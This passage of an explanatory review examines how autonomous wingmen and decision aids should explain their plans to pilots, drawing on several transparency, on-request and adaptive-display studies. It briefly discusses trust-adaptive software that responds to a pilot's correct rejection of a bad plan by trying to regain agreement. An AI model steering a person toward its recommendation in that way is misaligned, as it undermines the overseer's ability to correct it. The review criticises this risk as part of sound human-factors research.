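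A display that shows only departures from the plan also depends on the wingman's software to detect them. Suppose a wingman departs from the plan on ten legs out of 100 and reports nine of those departures. On a leg with no report, the chance that it has departed is 1 in 91, about 1 per cent. If jamming or a bad sensor cuts the reports to five, the chance rises to 5 in 95, about 5 per cent. The pilot then gets fewer messages even though the wingman needs closer watching. Regular confirmations would reveal a failed radio link, but the wingman would keep sending them if it wrongly judged its position to be correct.

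### An experiment on when to explain

Lyons's 2013 model allowed a robot to convey information before, during or after its work with a person. *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, including Lyons, 2022) combined this model with the Army's three levels of transparency and applied the result to all three stages.

One group of researchers worked with software that helps Air Force operators defend against small drones. It ranks the possible responses to each drone but does not show why a response is unavailable. In some conditions it may act on its own, which can confuse operators who do not know what those conditions are.

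Under the proposed scheme, operators would learn the software's purpose and design in training. A briefing before each mission would cover how the software will handle it, and a review afterwards would cover what it did. During the mission, the display could show the permitted responses (Level 1), the rules of engagement behind them (Level 2) and how the permitted responses will change as the drone moves (Level 3). Operators could ask for more or less detail at each stage, in some cases by voice. Barber and colleagues expect experienced operators to eventually need only occasional clarifications during a mission.

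They report no results, because the experiment was still a proposal. It would compare six groups of people, each with explanations at different stages:

| Group | In training | Before each mission | During each mission | After each mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
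| 6 | No | No | No | No |

Each group would train once, then repeat the other stages over several missions while the researchers measured trust, reliance and common ground (how far the person and the software share an understanding of the task).

Group 3 offers the best test of Miller's argument. If its members did as well as group 5 and better than group 6, designers would have good reason to take explanations off the mission display. But no group gets explanations only during the mission, which is how most laboratory displays have worked. The experiment therefore could not show whether a designer who can put explanations in only one place should choose the briefing or the display.

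Barber and colleagues also note that experimenters cannot remove all information about the software's goal, progress and status, because operators need some of it to do the task. They suggest varying explanations of the software's underlying methods instead. That would test how well people learn the software's general behavior, but not whether they can manage without being told the reason for a particular plan.

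The experiment would also need about 384 operators to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between any two groups. The proposal does not specify how often the software would be wrong, which matters for testing whether briefed operators catch more of its mistakes.

### Letting the user ask

Another way to reduce reading is to keep the reasons off the screen until the pilot asks for them. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the two experiments reported in 2025, in which participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles. They thought participants who asked for the reasons would value them more and so examine them more thoroughly, which might help participants reject more bad advice.

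In one block of 50 missions, students could choose between the plain display and the full one. In the first experiment, they chose after viewing the mission for six seconds, before the advice appeared. In the second, they started with the plain display and could click for the full one at any time.

| Measure | First experiment (73 students) | Second experiment (88 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Missions on which students chose the full display | 39% | 43% |
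| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

Students chose the full display on about 41 per cent of missions across the two experiments. The researchers had made it as easy as possible to choose, with no delay and little clutter, so when students didn't choose it, they were probably reluctant to process more information. In the first experiment, students rated the missions for which they chose the full display as harder than the others (5.5 out of 10, against 3.9).

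Letting students choose whether to see the agent's reasons did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. In the first experiment, students who looked at the reasons on fewer than half the missions accepted good advice almost as often as they did with the full display (a hit rate of 0.91 against 0.92), which preserved most of that display's small gain. But, as with the full display, they leaned more towards agreeing with the agent and did not catch more of its mistakes. They also rated their workload higher in the block with a choice, although that block was shorter. Workload did not increase in the second experiment.

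These averages cannot show whether the full display helped on the missions where students asked for it. Those missions were harder to begin with, so a simple comparison with the others would be unfair. The researchers also suggest that students may have misjudged the difficulty or their own ability, and so not asked at the right times.

Difficulty may also be the wrong signal for when to ask for the agent's reasons. A student asks for help when the calculation looks hard, but the agent can overlook a storm on an easy mission too. In an invented example, an agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 recommendations, and people catch 12 of them with the plain display and 16 with the reasons. If they ask for the reasons on 41 recommendations, and are no more likely to ask when the agent is wrong, they catch about 14. They would catch all 16 only if every mistake were among the 41.

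An earlier experiment looks more favourable to showing information on request. In 2020 Mor Vered and colleagues compared people who requested information about an agent as they needed it with people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the first group requested information on 68 per cent of trials. That group decided faster and trusted the agent more, with similar accuracy.

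The two studies agree on accuracy but differ on speed, possibly because they compared asking with different alternatives. Asking lets people skip some items they would otherwise have to step through, which takes time. The Australian students saw the full display all at once, so they could already skip parts of it by not looking. Asking may therefore save time compared with a forced sequence but not compared with a well-designed screen.

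A pilot with ten seconds also loses time by asking. Saying "Why B?" takes about a second, and a spoken answer of eight words takes about three more at a normal talking speed. The pilot can keep looking outside during those four seconds, but has only six left, minus the time spent deciding to ask.

Showing information on request fails when the pilot has no doubts to prompt a question. In the radar attack, B's plan looked reasonable from the route alone, so the pilot had no reason to ask about it. A pilot who trusts the wingman too much will ask too few questions, and Barber and colleagues warn that people who control how much an agent explains may make their misplaced trust worse.

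### Letting software decide

Software could instead choose the display for the pilot. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system that estimates a person's trust and workload and changes the display in response.

In the experiments, online participants searched 15 buildings on each of three missions and chose light or heavy armour for each building. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and anyone who met them in light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury. A robot checked each building first and recommended which armour to wear, and it was right 70 per cent of the time.

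The low-transparency display showed only the robot's finding and recommendation. The medium one added a bar showing the danger the robot's sensors had measured. The high one also added seven thermal images from inside the building, so participants could check the finding themselves.

Akash and colleagues treated trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low. The software inferred trust from whether the person followed the recommendation, and workload from the person's response time. They used the behaviour of 196 people to estimate how each display tended to change these states. In their model, a person with high trust follows the recommendation 98 per cent of the time, and a person with low trust rejects it more than 99 per cent of the time. A response faster than about 1.2 seconds suggests low workload.

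After every decision, the software updates its estimates and picks the display with the best expected score:

score = −[ζ × (search time + injury time) + (1 − ζ) × response time]

The designer sets the weight ζ between 0 and 1. At 0.5, a second lost to a bad choice of armour counts the same as a second spent deciding. At 0.95, it counts 19 times as much.

The weight matters because the thermal images can save time but can also slow a person's responses by raising their workload. In the study, someone who always follows the robot spends an average of 8 seconds per building, and someone who ignores it and always wears heavy armour spends 7. Perfect choices would take 5 seconds, so the images can save a person who follows the robot at most 3 seconds per building. But the model's average response time is 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 under high workload, so a person loses 2.3 seconds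 if the images raise their workload from low to high. With the weight at 0.5, the software never showed the images.

Akash and colleagues then tested three values of the weight ζ on about 200 new participants. Constant high transparency had given the best decisions and the slowest responses. When the software adjusted transparency, decision quality and response time both fell between the results for constant high and constant low transparency, and moved closer to the high results as ζ rose.

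A designer can use this to balance accuracy and speed. But a display that switched at random between the images and the plain report would probably also fall between the two extremes. The researchers did not test such a display, so the results do not show how much the estimates of trust and workload contributed.

Those estimates can be badly wrong. The model starts with an 87 per cent probability that a person's trust is high. If the person then rejects a recommendation, Bayes' rule cuts that to about 13 per cent, even if the recommendation was wrong and the person knew it. Akash and colleagues designed the software to raise trust when the robot recommended heavy armour, the cautious choice, and in those cases it responded to low trust with the display most likely to raise it. Cockpit software that followed the same rule could respond to a pilot's correct refusal of a bad plan by trying to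 regain the pilot's agreement.

Response time is also an unreliable signal of workload. A pilot may answer slowly because of a radio call, and the software would mistake the delay for high workload caused by the decision. The software would also have few answers to learn from. The participants made 45 decisions one after another, but a pilot might approve a handful of plans in an hour, so the latest estimate could be many minutes old when a threat appears.

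Akash and colleagues note that their software sometimes changed the display rapidly from one decision to the next, although they had fitted the model to people who saw a constant display. A pilot who has learned where to find the arrival time may lose a second looking for it after the display changes. The attention system that Smith and Schnell tested in flight avoids this problem if it only directs the pilot's eyes and doesn't change what the display shows.

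### Pricing an explanation in bits

The weight ζ balances good decisions against quick ones. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, apply a similar balance to the explanation itself. They treat an explanation as a compressed description, which takes less effort to absorb the more it leaves out. Their method, the information bottleneck, looks for the description Z that maximises

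I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

X is the full detail and Y is what the user needs to predict. I(Y; Z) is how many bits of information Z carries about Y, and I(X; Z), the complexity, is how many it carries about X. The designer chooses β, which sets how heavily complexity is penalized.

In this invented example, a wingman's software has assigned a risk between 0 and 1 to each of eight equally likely sectors: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The map can show these risks in more or less detail. The error is the average squared difference between the true risk and the pilot's best possible guess from the map.

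| What the map shows | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One colour for all sectors | 0 bits | 0.109 |
| Two colours, one for sectors 1 to 4 and one for 5 to 8 | 1 bit | 0.004 |
| Two colours, alternating from sector to sector | 1 bit | 0.109 |
| A separate value for each sector | 3 bits | 0 |

The first sensible split uses one bit and removes nearly all the error. Showing the exact values takes two more bits and reduces the error very little further. A poor split also uses one bit but removes almost none of the error, so the number of items on a display is a poor measure of how useful it is.

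Sanneman and colleagues tested whether such quantities match what people experience. In one experiment, 51 online participants studied a grid of 25 squares, each worth a different amount to a software agent. The explanation grouped the squares into one to eight coloured regions. Participants ranked features of the grid by their value to the agent and drew the best path across it.

Participants whose groupings were less accurate did worse on both tests, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.97. When the values were scattered at random, more complex groupings went with higher NASA-TLX workload (correlation 0.53). When the values changed smoothly across the grid, the correlation was 0.23 and not significant, perhaps because smooth patterns are easy to take in however many regions they have. Across both grids combined, the link between complexity and workload was reliable.

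In a second experiment, 47 participants received explanations of the value of different colours. More accurate explanations again helped them rank the features, but did not help them choose a better path. The pictures were more complicated this time, so even a good compression may fail if the designer draws it badly.

Participants had no time limit and were learning what an agent values, not judging its advice. The experiments therefore support a trade-off between understanding and effort, but they do not show how many bits a pilot can absorb in three seconds. The designer also still has to choose Y. If Y is the danger in each sector, the software would probably drop the age of a single missile report early on, although the pilot needed that fact in the radar attack.

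Because a designer can make these choices on the ground, the software doesn't have to estimate the pilot's state of mind in flight. It could store several versions of an explanation and select one based on the time left, which it can usually calculate more reliably than it can infer the pilot's trust. If ten seconds remained before B's turning point, the pilot would see the circle around the battery and the age of the report, but with three seconds left, the pilot would see only the forecast that B will arrive late.

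None of these researchers tested such a rule. It would fail if a new threat shortened the deadline after the software had picked the longer version. Pilots would also need to be trained that a sparse display means time is short, not that the plan is simple.
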